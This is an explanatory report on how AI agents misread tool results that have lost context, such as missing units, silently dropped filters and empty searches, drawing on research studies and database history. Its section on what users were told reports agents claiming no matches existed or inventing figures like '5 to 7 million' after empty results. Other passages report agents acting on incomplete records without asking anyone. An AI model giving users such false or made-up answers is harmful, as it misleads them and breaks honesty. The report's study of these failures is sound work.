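# How AI agents misuse tool results that have lost their context

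## What a tool result tells an agent and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The large language model (LLM) requests an action, such as a database search, reads the result and chooses its next request, until it judges the task complete. The model therefore depends on the text its tools return. That text can be entirely accurate and still lead to a wrong action because it lacks information needed to apply it, such as the unit of a number, the date of a reading, or the fact that a search stopped after 20 records when thousands matched. Tool-interface decontextualisation is the loss of such information between the tool and the model.

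### From the tool to the model

A tool is any outside program that the model can invoke, such as a search index, a weather service, or a function that cancels an invoice. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns a tool result. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles the text that the model reads on each turn, so the model has no access to a fact that the tool or the harness leaves out.

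All of this text has to fit in the context window, the amount that a model can read at one time. Models also recall information from the window less accurately as it fills, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's companion post, *Writing effective tools for agents*, therefore advises toolmakers to return only the most useful information. In its example, a response from the messaging service Slack shrinks from 206 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 72 once the tool drops the message identifiers. Some later calls need those identifiers, so the tool also offers the long form. Shortening tool results is useful, but it is also one way they lose context.

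Many tools provide the harness with a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and permitted values of their inputs or outputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, is an open standard that uses schemas to connect tools and data sources to AI applications. In an example from its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a weather tool's output schema describes one field as the temperature in Celsius, but the result contains only the number 22.5. Without the schema, a model cannot tell whether 22.5 means a mild day in Celsius or one well below freezing in Fahrenheit. A simpler weather tool on the same page includes the unit in its result, returning "72°F" as text. The protocol permits both designs and makes output schemas optional. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out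 that MCP gives an agent access to sources but does not establish whether their contents are relevant, trustworthy or fresh.

### An invoice with six things missing

Consider an invented case. A company instructs an agent to cancel unpaid invoices that are more than 90 days old. The agent calls a search tool and receives this record:

`{"id": 4471, "amount": 1200, "age": 93}`

The right action depends on facts that the record omits, even if every value in it is correct and cancelling seems obvious because 93 exceeds 90.

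| Omitted fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Filter applied | The server may have ignored the word "unpaid" and returned every old invoice, including those that customers have settled. |
| Currency and unit | An age of 93 could mean days or hours. An amount of 1200 could mean dollars or cents. |
| Date of the reading | The customer may have paid since the tool last read the ledger. |
| Source | The record could come from the ledger or from a spreadsheet that a colleague once exported. |
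| Completeness | Invoice 4471 could be the only match or the first of several hundred. |
| Live system or test copy | In a test copy, number 4471 may belong to an invented customer, while the cancellation tool operates on the real ledger. |

An accounts clerk would already know most of this because she chose the program, typed the search and knows which currency the firm bills in. The model can recover a little of it from its own tool call, which is still in its context window. It can tell from the call that it asked for unpaid invoices, but not whether the server applied the filter.

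### When an omission counts as lost context

Every tool result omits something, and most omissions are harmless. This report counts context as lost when two situations that call for different actions produce the same delivered text. This is a working criterion proposed here, not one taken from the literature. "Delivered text" means everything in the context window when the model decides, including schemas and earlier results. Whether an omission counts as lost context depends on the task. The missing currency doesn't count when the instruction is to cancel invoices by age, because it doesn't affect which ones to cancel. If the company instead wants to cancel invoices under $100, the agent should cancel an invoice for 1200 cents but not one for 1200 dollars.

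The criterion also implies a minimum error rate. Suppose that among records identical to this one, a share *p* belongs to paid invoices, which the agent should leave alone, and a share 1 − *p* to unpaid ones, which it should cancel. Because the text is the same in both cases, the agent must cancel with the same probability *q* in both. It then cancels a paid invoice with probability *pq* and fails to cancel an unpaid one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The error rate is the sum of these two probabilities, which is linear in *q*, so its minimum is at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1. Always cancelling gives an error rate of *p* and never cancelling gives 1 − *p*, so no policy can have an error rate below min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

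If *p* = 0.3, an agent is wrong 30% of the time if it always cancels, 70% if it never cancels, and 42% if it cancels at random in 70% of cases to match the odds. A more capable model may estimate *p* better and so choose a better policy, but it cannot get its error rate below 30% from this text. This bound counts errors without weighing the damage they do. If a wrongful cancellation does 10 units of damage and a missed one does 1, the expected damage is 3 units for cancelling and 0.7 for leaving the invoice alone. The agent should then leave the invoice alone, even though it will be wrong more often.

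Adding a second model to check the first does not help if both read the same incomplete tool output. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested this on a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its tools returned 20 documents from 1920 with the message "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search coverage, result totals and estimated values, and had three verifier models judge each one against the tool's output. The verifiers accepted the answers in all 90 verdicts when the output had the incomplete wording, and rejected them in all 90 when it stated the limits. In a separate control, Jeffries gave verifiers the missing facts and asked whether 46 false answers that agents had written about coverage and totals were correct. They accepted none, so the models could recognise these errors when they had the relevant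 facts.

An agent can get its error rate below the bound by making another call whose result differs between the two situations. Repeating the same search doesn't help. A separate query for the payment status of invoice 4471 could reduce the error rate to zero, or to 5% if the status is right 95% of the time in both situations. With *p* = 0.3, a status check that is right less than 70% of the time is useless, because the agent does at least as well by ignoring it and cancelling.

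*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports an experiment on whether agents make the extra call. A count showed the agent that a second matching record existed, one search away. Most of the agents opened that record in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely acted in the runs where they opened it, but acted in about three quarters of the runs where they did not. This is only an association, because the agents chose whether to look. The newest models opened the second record every time and almost never acted. Raising the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased how often it opened the record from under 10% to over 90%. It still nearly always acted when there was only one record, so the extra caution was appropriately selective.

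The cancellation tool could also check the ledger itself and refuse to cancel a paid invoice. More generally, *EviCraft* (2026), a study of agents in the game Minecraft, treats the model and its interface as one acting system, whose information includes whatever either part reads. The bound applies to the model's choice, but a well-built tool can stop a bad choice from taking effect. The agent could also decline to act and ask a person, though agents often fail to do so. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the experimenters withheld one decisive record from three agents across 43 cases. This reduced how often the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in roughly half of the episodes they completed.

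### Three causes of misuse

A tool's result may lack necessary context from the start, as the archive tool's count of 20 did. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found many other cases when they audited 15 biological databases and related resources through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows the probability that a peptide kills microbes and the probability that it damages red blood cells. The database's API omits both, so an agent that asks about a peptide receives a valid response without them.

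Context can also be lost between the original response and the model. The API of ClinVar, an archive of human genetic variants, returns a field that identifies which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The ToolUniverse wrapper, which converts API responses into tool results, drops that field. A harness can also remove context by truncating a long result, or by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the agent's history with a summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction may discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

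Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures and traced 52 to the API layer and 25 to the wrapper layer. They caution against treating these proportions as typical. Their method also biases the count toward faults upstream of the agent, because they looked for test cases by comparing documentation, APIs and wrappers, which is a poor way to find an agent's own mistakes.

Those mistakes belong to the remaining cause, in which the model receives the context but disregards it. In the historical archive, documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item. Jeffries labelled the document numbers as such and asked for a scan number that the result did not contain. Agents still made an unsupported claim in 113 of 120 answers, mostly by giving the document number as the scan number. By the criterion above, the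 result had lost no context, because the label distinguished the two cases. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests for a related fault with trap questions, in which the tool returns one value and the model has probably memorised another. An answer that gives the memorised value shows that the model did not use the result. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han in which agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved, and a rule that rejected such answers raised accuracy.

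One can test which cause is at work by supplying the missing facts, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Jeffries did this with three model families and 32 test cases. Better wording cut unsupported claims from 100% to 8% for search coverage, from 62% to 0% for result totals and from 100% to 20% for estimated values, but only from 100% to 94% for the identifiers. So missing context largely explains the first three problems but not the identifier problem. The evidence is limited because all the cases came from known defects in one system and the agents could make no further calls. The improved wording also included instructions as well as facts, so some of the gain may come from telling the model what to do.

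Some errors are hard to classify as either misinterpretation or missing context. ChIP-Atlas, a database of protein–DNA binding, reports a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(*Q*), where *Q* is a measure of statistical significance. A score of 50 means *Q* = 0.00001, and a score of 100 means *Q* = 0.0000000001. An agent in the audit treated the score as a general measure of confidence, which Singh and colleagues classed as a misinterpretation by the agent. The formula was in the tool's documentation, but if that documentation never entered the context window, the error is better classified as missing context.

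### Neighbouring faults and a borrowed word

A result that has lost its context differs from a false one. If the ledger puts the age of invoice 4471 at 39 days and the tool returns 93, stating the units or filters won't correct the number. Choosing the wrong tool is also a separate fault. An agent that searches price quotations when it needs invoices makes its mistake before it gets a result, although a result that named its source might let it notice. Anthropic likewise lists calling the wrong tool, supplying wrong parameters and making too few calls separately from processing a response incorrectly.

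*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) separately disturbed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool output and the running environment, in 15,456 test instances across seven models. Handling disturbed output was the main bottleneck. This identifies the weak stage but doesn't isolate the effect of lost context, because disturbed outputs can be false as well as incomplete.

"Tool-interface decontextualisation" is a descriptive name, not an established term, and researchers study its parts under other headings. Singh and colleagues, for example, speak of a silent failure when a call appears to succeed but the information is inadequate for the task and nothing discloses the shortfall. In language research, "decontextualization" means nearly the opposite. *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the word to Parikh and colleagues in 2020. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues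 (2021) defined the task as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it outside its original setting, without changing its meaning. "She signed it that year" becomes a sentence with a name, a document and a date. In that sense, the invoice record needs more decontextualization, so that it includes its payment status, units and time of reading and can stand alone.

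## When an empty or plausible result answers a different question

The agent in the invoice example asked for unpaid invoices but couldn't tell whether the server had applied that filter. Most tools query outside services through an application programming interface (API), and a web API attaches a three-digit HTTP status code to each reply. Codes in the 400s mean the request was faulty, codes in the 500s mean the server failed, and 200 means success. A 200 doesn't show whether the server applied the filter, so the agent can only check the body of the reply.

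A server reports success when a search finds nothing, because the search itself ran. It often reports success for a misinterpreted search too. Suppose a database labels vice presidents `vp` and a request asks for `vice_president`. A simple server compares that text with each record's label, finds no match and returns an empty list. It would return the same empty list for a valid job title that nobody currently holds. Other servers skip any part of a request they cannot interpret and answer the rest. API designers call this lenient handling, whereas a strict server rejects the request with an error.

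### Four calls to a people-search service

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, demonstrate both behaviours at one commercial service that searches for people by seniority and employer size. The service returned HTTP 200 with no error field for all four of their requests.

| Call | Number of employees | Seniority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
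| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

Call 1 follows the service's conventions, in which `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. Call 2 replaces `vp` with a synonym, and the count falls to zero without a warning (a silent empty result). An agent that saw only this result could conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

Call 3 writes the range with a hyphen and returns the same count as call 4, which has no range, so the server evidently discarded the filter (a silent drop). Only 28,417 of the 160,884 people, about 18%, meet the condition in the request. Li and colleagues consider silent drops more dangerous than silent empty results, because a careful reader may doubt a zero but has little reason to doubt a large, plausible number.

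How much an agent should doubt an empty result depends on the question. Let *a* be the probability that no record matches what the agent meant to ask for, and let *u* be the probability that the request contains a value the server does not recognise. If the two are independent and an unrecognised value always gives an empty result, the probability that an empty result reflects a true absence is *a* / (*a* + *u*(1 − *a*)). With *u* = 0.1, this is 91% if *a* = 0.5, but only 9% if *a* = 0.01. An agent that finds no engineers in the United States should therefore suspect its query first.

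Li and colleagues advise repeating an empty search without the filter. This can expose a silent drop, but it can't show whether an empty result is genuine, because the unfiltered search returns plenty of records whether the server failed to recognise the filter's value or recognised it and found no matches. Sending a nonsense value would be more informative. An error would show that the server checks values, making the earlier empty result more credible. If the nonsense value also returns no records, both explanations remain possible.

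### Comparing calls to expose a silent failure

Li and colleagues automated this kind of comparison as a differential probe. They credit the underlying idea to earlier work by Segura and colleagues on testing web APIs. For each parameter, the probe takes these steps:

1. It sends a base call without the parameter, twice.
2. It sends the base call plus a valid value for the parameter.
3. It sends the base call plus an altered version of that value.
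4. It gives each result a signature, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five records, and compares the signatures.

| Result of the altered call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same signature as the valid call | Normalised: the server interpreted the variant correctly |
| No records, although the valid call returned some | Silent empty result |
| Same signature as the base call | Silent drop |
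| Anything else | Silent coercion: the server read the value as something else |

The test of the employee range in the people search uses call 4 as the base, call 1 as the valid call and call 3 as the altered one. Calls 3 and 4 match, so the verdict is a silent drop. The altered values imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as synonyms, changes of case or spacing, numbers outside the permitted range and misspelt parameter names.

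The probe uses several controls to avoid false verdicts. It excludes an endpoint (the address that handles one type of request) if the base call returns nothing, because there is then nothing to compare. It excludes a parameter if the service rejects the supposedly valid value, or if that value leaves the base result unchanged, because the probe then couldn't detect whether the service had silently dropped the parameter. Live databases also change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 records and then 3,216,042, so the probe repeats the base call to set a tolerance for each endpoint. One vendor used the same error code for excessive traffic and faulty requests, so the team spaced out its requests and repeated every rejected one, since a rejection caused by a faulty request would recur.

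Of 135 parameters, the team excluded 42 that had no visible effect and 22 whose valid value the service rejected, which left 71. Excluding the 42 probably hides some silent drops, because a parameter that the server always ignores also has no visible effect. Small result sets make it hard to tell an ignored filter from a working one. If half of all records satisfy a filter and the unfiltered search returns two records, a working filter will keep both a quarter of the time.

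Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use two related checks. The simpler one changes the filter's value and flags the filter if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of 28 filter names that real APIs had ignored. The other check relies on an identity. For any conditions X and Y,

N(X and Y) + N(X and not Y) = N(X),

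where N is the number of matching records. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 tumour samples, of which 30 passed quality control. A correct server returns 30 and 70, which add up to 100. A server that ignores the quality filter returns 100 both times, and the sum of 200 exposes the fault.

A consistent error can still satisfy the identity. If the server matches only the beginning of a label, it may count samples marked "pass-with-warnings" as "pass" and return 45 and 55, which still add up to 100. Missing values can also break the identity, because it assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it.

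### Constraints in prose and constraints in a schema

Li and colleagues studied what predicts whether a faulty request produces an error or fails silently, focusing on where the vendor states the permitted values. A description written for people might read "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." A schema can instead contain an enum, a complete list of permitted values that software can check a request against before sending it.

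They first audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public documents written in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web APIs. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, such as an enum, a required format or a numeric limit. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one description stated a constraint that the schema omitted.

The other 84.8% of parameters are not all risky, because many of them, such as a person's name or a search phrase, have no fixed list of values to declare. The audit found that just 0.3% of parameters had their allowed values listed in the description but not in the schema. This may be an undercount, because the text matching was conservative and 29.4% of parameters had no description to search. The share was 2.4% among the 1,966 parameters available through Monid, a commercial service that connects callers to many vendors' tools. Li and colleagues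 suggest that public specifications often come from source code, which already contains the enum, while people who write descriptions for agents by hand tend to put the allowed values in a sentence.

The team then ran live tests through Monid and scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. They set aside the variants that servers interpreted correctly. All 111 altered requests returned an explicit error when the schema contained a checkable constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only prose stated the constraint.

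The perfect score provides little information about the vendors, because Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors and those requests never reached a vendor. The tests do support the narrower claim that a validator can stop a bad value only if the schema includes a constraint it can check. Monid's error messages were also more useful than the vendors', because all 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the permitted values, while all 14 vendor rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

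The silent failure rate for prose-only constraints is uncertain. The paper's headline figure is 72%, but its breakdown by vendor gives 78% (64 of 82 cases), perhaps because the breakdown includes unstable endpoints that the headline figure leaves out. Silent failure is the usual outcome on either count, but three vendors account for 35 of the 64 failures. The team tested only read-only endpoints that cost at most two cents a call, so the rate may not hold for other services.

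All four authors disclose affiliations with Monid, which provides central validation and so benefits from a finding that favours it. They reply that the results reflect poorly on Monid's own vendors and that the public audit does not depend on Monid. They also released an identifier for every call so that others can retrieve the results.

In a test that did not rely on Monid, Dip and colleagues sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten returned HTTP 200 and the unfiltered count for at least one wrong name, while the other five rejected the unknown names with an error. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, 691 times the correct number. Three of the 15 APIs also silently ignored a misspelt value in a correctly named filter.

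Publishing the permitted names did not prevent these failures, because the list also has to be enforced. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 13 of the APIs and found a parameter list for every operation, yet nine of the 13 had ignored names outside the list. In an experiment on nine real APIs, they gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Agents running seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, although they were right 92.1% of the time with correct documentation. When the harness rejected any parameter not on the published list, wrong counts fell to 21.0%.

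More capable models were also vulnerable. Three versions of GPT-5.6 reported wrong counts in 57.8% of runs with the faulty documentation and in none with the correct version. The experimenters planted the documentation errors, so these rates don't show how often agents encounter such errors. Checking names against a list also can't catch a bad value. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid iNaturalist filter, every answer from the open models was wrong even with the name check in place.

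### How twelve models handled an unfamiliar vocabulary

Li and colleagues also gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, and ran the resulting calls against live services. They argue that the simulated tools in many agent benchmarks would hide the problem, because a simulator builds its replies from documentation, which contains no warning that the server will ignore a filter.

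The main experiment covered three parameters at one people-search vendor, none of which had an enum. The description of the departments parameter gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. The models failed to use an accepted term in all 88 attempts and got empty results. The descriptions of the other two parameters listed the accepted terms, and only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently.

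The team then added an enum to each parameter. Silent failures for departments fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. For the two parameters whose accepted values were already listed in prose, failures fell from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176. The full prose lists had worked almost as well as the enums, so most of the gain probably came from showing the models the accepted words. Software can also enforce an enum, but that was rarely necessary here because only 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside the list.

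The 88 failures are narrow evidence because they all concern one parameter, and the team chose requests whose obvious wording the vendor did not accept. The models also tended to produce the same calls, so the 815 calls across the tool-call experiments included only 44 distinct ones. Tests at two other vendors produced 355 tool calls and no silent empty results. One of those services did not document its language codes, but the models supplied `en` for English without it.

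A non-empty result can still be wrong, so the 0 of 89 figure does not show that the models found the right people. Li and colleagues list the accepted department terms, which include `it`, `product` and `research` but no term for engineers. A model restricted to that list has to choose a related category, and the service then returns plausible records that answer a different question.

In a related problem, called a semantic downgrade, the model weakens its request to fit the documented vocabulary. A car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and received 21 ordinary-looking listings. The differential probe cannot detect this, because the server correctly answers the weaker request. Adding the missing term to an enum eliminated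 the error.

Enums and other schema constraints can also cause errors. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that an enum of tool names can remove the option of calling no tool. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that forcing small models' output to follow a tool schema in a calendar task cut accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, even though every call was valid with or without the constraint. Nearly all the failures were meetings of the wrong length.

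Longer schemas can also lead models to make up parameter values. When the people-search tool exposed all twenty of its parameters, two of the twelve models made every call with values they could not have known, while five never did this. Li and colleagues therefore showed the models only the three relevant parameters in the main experiment. Real tools often expose more than three, and each extra field with an unstated constraint can cause a silent failure.

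### What the users were told

An empty result does harm only if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. To test for this, Li and colleagues let the models read the results, make further calls and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. One of the questions was how many people work in engineering roles at US companies, and a result of zero should have looked absurd.

The models tried another value in 11 of the 94 runs (12%), and none of these attempts found the missing records. For information security staff, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database used `it`. One model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records. If it had reported that number as the answer, that would have been another silent drop.

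In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without qualification. In 12% it invented a figure; one model estimated that 5 to 7 million people work in engineering roles, although the tool had returned nothing. In control runs where the tool returned real records, the models did not claim that there were none, so the empty results caused the false negatives.

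The paper describes the 12% as the share of silent failures that the models detected, but that figure counts only retries. One model warned the user that the department filter might need a different value but did not try one. The models may therefore have at least partly recognized the problem in more than 12% of their answers. Most answers included some hedge, but this leaves the user to resolve the doubt with less information than the agent had.

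*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that tools label empty matches and failed lookups differently, but a server that treats an unknown word as valid would still report an empty match. Even when a search tool explicitly refused to answer, some models in *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) answered from memory, while others abstained.

### Silent failures in scientific tools

The ToolUniverse audit by Singh and colleagues covered a wider class of failures. They sampled 63 scientific resources at random and had an AI coding agent compare each one's website, documentation, API and ToolUniverse wrapper. Where these disagreed, the coding agent wrote a request to test for a failure. Another agent carried out the request through ToolUniverse without being asked to look for the failure. If the failure appeared, the team ran four more requests aimed at it. If it didn't, they ran two more.

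Two authors then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed the 91 failures. Most arose in the API or the wrapper, but 14 arose in the underlying resource, in the agent's interpretation or somewhere the team could not determine. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 instances. Another 20 involved search, filtering or ranking, where a response can answer a different question from the one asked.

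In one such case, an agent had to search ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry of medical studies, for studies with "FDAAA 801 violations". FDAAA 801 is a US law on reporting trial results. The agent searched for the whole phrase and got an empty response, because the correct search term was just "FDAAA 801". Singh and colleagues attribute this failure to the agent, whereas Li and colleagues would probably blame the interface for not disclosing the accepted term. ClinicalTrials.gov was one of the five APIs that rejected misnamed filters in tests by Dip and colleagues, so strict checking of parameter names does not prevent this kind of empty result.

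An empty field in the same registry can also mean that a study has not posted its results. The website displays "No Results Posted" for such a study, but the ToolUniverse wrapper returns a success status and an empty list of outcomes. An agent could conclude that the study had no outcomes to report.

Other results were plausible but answered a different question. ChIP-Atlas, the protein–DNA binding database, files phospho-SMAD3, which is SMAD3 with a phosphate group attached, under SMAD3. A search for the modified form can therefore return valid records about the protein in general. The difference can matter to a biologist because the modification changes how the protein behaves.

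Singh and colleagues tested places where they already suspected a fault, so the 91 failures, 46% of the test cases, show how often their suspicions were right, not how often scientific tools fail. Suppose a database receives 1,000 different kinds of request, and a comparison of its documents raises suspicions about ten of them. If five of the ten fail and the other 990 work, the audit's failure rate is 50%, but only 0.5% of all the kinds of request fail. Estimating how often agents meet these failures would require a random sample of the calls they make.

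The paper describes the 15 resources in one place as randomly selected and in another as chosen because they had documented candidate failures. If they were chosen for their suspected failures, even the 46% may not apply to the other 48 resources in the original sample.

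## What a value refers to: fields, units, identifiers and systems

Even when a server applies every filter correctly and returns the record the agent requested, the agent can act wrongly because it mistakes what a value in that record refers to. In the invoice example, 1200 could be dollars or cents, and the record could come from the live ledger or a test copy.

### A refund in the wrong unit

Suppose a billing tool returns `"amount": 1200`, in cents, for a customer who paid twice and is owed $12. If an agent reads the value as dollars and its refund tool takes dollars, it enters 1200 and overpays by $1,188. If the refund tool takes cents, an agent that copies the number pays the right sum, though it may then write to the customer and promise $1,200. A more careful agent with the same misreading would convert $1,200 to 120,000 cents and also overpay by $1,188. The effect of the misreading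 therefore depends on the next tool, and a developer who tests only one pair of tools may never see the error.

When an agent compares values with a threshold, the same mistake leads to wrong decisions about many records. Suppose refunds above $500 need a manager's approval and the amount field is in cents. An agent that reads the field as dollars asks for approval whenever it exceeds 500, instead of 50,000, so the manager spends time reviewing refunds above $5 and up to $500 that don't need approval. Mistaking dollars for cents is worse, because the agent then pays every refund above $500 and up to $50,000 without approval.

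An agent can do some tasks correctly without knowing the unit. It can sort invoices by size, or work out what share of the total one customer owes, whether the amounts are in dollars or cents, as long as they are all in the same unit. If the invoices are in different currencies, the agent can get these tasks wrong, for example by ranking 1,200 yen above 900 dollars.

A missing time zone shifts a value instead of multiplying it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) includes a flight record with a departure from Munich at 18:40 and an arrival in Helsinki at 22:10, both without time zones. Subtracting the times gives three and a half hours, but the record's duration field holds 9000, which is two and a half hours if the unit is seconds. Both times are correct local times, and Helsinki is an hour ahead of Munich. The journey continues to Stockholm,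 which keeps the same time as Munich, so an agent that ignored time zones would get the correct total of five hours and ten minutes despite getting the first leg wrong.

An agent in *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents through reflection, made a currency error when a user asked for a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 RMB, the Chinese currency. A conversion tool returned 2,857.14 US dollars, but the agent passed 20,000 to the tool that sets the limit, which takes dollars. This set the limit at seven times the intended amount. The agent then noticed that its figure was in RMB and corrected the limit before the user's next request. The paper presents this as an example of recovery, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such errors. This agent also had the converted sum and knew which currency the tool expected, which was enough information to catch the error.

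Models differ in how well they use a unit they can see. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions to arithmetic problems in which a unit had been changed. When 180 minutes was replaced with the equivalent 10,800 seconds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the mismatch and gave the right answer. GPT-4o mini accepted an altered value and used it to reach an answer of 9,600 seconds. These are only two examples, and the paper advises caution about its unit results because many of the questions did not specify the unit of the answer.

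*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found a more regular fault in Mistral Small 4. The model scored 69.9% on unit conversions even after the scorers allowed for differences in format, and some of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. Such errors would occur if the model worked out a length as 250 centimetres and then wrote 250 metres, but the outputs cannot show whether this is the cause. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of question, with the model scoring 98% on combining volumes. Stating the unit is therefore necessary for some tasks but does not guarantee a correct conversion.

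### An older problem in databases

Database researchers met the same problem long before language models. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares three financial databases that gave the net income of the carmaker Daimler-Benz as 346,577, 614,995 and 615,000,000. According to the lecture's table of conventions, these figures are in thousands of US dollars, thousands of German marks and single marks, respectively. The two figures in marks agree once both are in the same scale, but at the lecture's exchange rate of 0.58 dollars to the mark, they come to about $356.7 million, 3% more than the dollar figure. The databases probably also differed in something else, such as the exchange rate they used or what they counted as income.

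Goh, Bressan and colleagues (1997), in *Context Interchange*, worked through a case in which such differences produce a false answer. One database holds companies' revenue and another holds their expenses, and a user asks which companies took in more than they spent. The entry for NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, is 1,000,000 in the revenue database and 5,000,000 in the expenses database. A direct comparison finds no profitable company and returns an empty answer. But the revenue database records yen in thousands, while the expenses database records single US dollars. At 0.0096 dollars to the yen, NTT's revenue is

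1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.0096 = $9,600,000,

which is well above its expenses. Neither database ignored a filter or held a wrong number, yet the empty answer was false.

Their solution was a program called a context mediator. Whoever runs a database declares once how it expresses money, and the user's side declares what the user expects. The mediator compares these declarations and rewrites the query before any database runs it. For the NTT question, it writes three versions of the comparison. Revenue in dollars stays unchanged, revenue in yen is multiplied by 1,000 and by the exchange rate, and revenue in any other currency is multiplied by the exchange rate alone. The mediator looks up each company's currency and the exchange rates in two other databases that the user never mentioned. This approach also takes less work than listing the conflicts between every pair of databases in advance,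 since ten databases need only ten declarations but form 45 pairs.

The mediator can also answer questions about the conventions. When a user asks which companies' figures the two sides scale differently, it returns NTT with the scale factors 1,000 and 1. An agent with a tool like this could check what a number meant before acting on it. People must still write the declarations and keep them correct, and a wrong declaration would make the mediator convert every value wrongly with no sign of an error.

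### True in one context

Goh and colleagues took their logic from McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context*, which the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in the early 1990s. Its basic formula, ist(*c*, *p*), means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of US legal history. In the same notation, slightly simplified, the NTT entries become

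ist(*c*₁, revenue(NTT, 1,000,000))

ist(*c*₂, expenses(NTT, 5,000,000)).

Comparing the two numbers makes no sense until a rule connects *c*₁ with *c*₂. McCarthy proposed rules for "lifting" a statement from one context into another. In one of his examples, a wire in a microwave oven carries a signal of 0 or 1, and the lifting rule is that the door is open exactly when the signal is 0. A program that has the signal but not the rule can't determine whether the door is open.

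Lifting can require more than arithmetic. McCarthy imagined that the US Air Force and General Electric each keep a database of jet engine prices, with different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. A fixed conversion rate can't turn one price into the other. He suggested translating both into a third context with a richer language that can express what each price covers.

A program can also enter a context by dropping the label *c* and reasoning from *p* alone. If it concludes *q*, it must restore the label when it leaves the context and record ist(*c*, *q*). An agent that reads 1200 in a billing system and writes "$1,200" in an email has left the billing system's context without restoring the label.

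People often manage without labels. McCarthy noted that a listener who hears an ambiguous sentence picks an interpretation that makes sense of what the speaker said, and he doubted that computers should usually make assertions that depend on such charity. Language model agents depend on it heavily. For example, an agent may read 1200 as dollars rather than cents because a $12 invoice seems too small to bother with. Such guesses will often be right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice. McCarthy also used "decontextualization" to mean rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense in a wider context. Later language research has traced the term to work from 2020, more than 25 years after he used it.

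McCarthy and his collaborator Buvač declined to define a context, yet treated contexts as formal objects that a program can enter, leave and place inside one another. The computational linguist Hirst argued that contexts can't be treated this way. McCarthy himself accepted that nobody can list all the shared assumptions behind a conversation. For tool results, Hirst's objection matters little when the missing item is a currency or a scale factor, because a short list of permitted values covers it. It matters more for the jet engine prices, where a tool's designer may not know which of the many assumptions behind a price will affect a later task.

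### The right field in the wrong record

An agent that knows the unit of every value can still take a number from the wrong place in a tool result. Kate and colleagues tested how well models read tool results in JSON, the nested format of names and values that many web APIs return. They collected real responses from six API endpoints for hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the endpoint. They used 50 templates to produce 1,298 questions with known answers. Of the questions, 580 required a single value, 394 required all the entries that met a condition, such as hotels with free parking, and 324 required combining entries, for example by counting them.

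Fifteen models answered the questions both directly, by reading the JSON, and by writing a short Python program that the experimenters ran on it. The results for three of the models, without a schema, show how much the better method depended on the question. The figures are the percentages of answers that were correct, ignoring differences in such things as capitalization and list order.

| Model | Method | Single value | Filtering | Combining |
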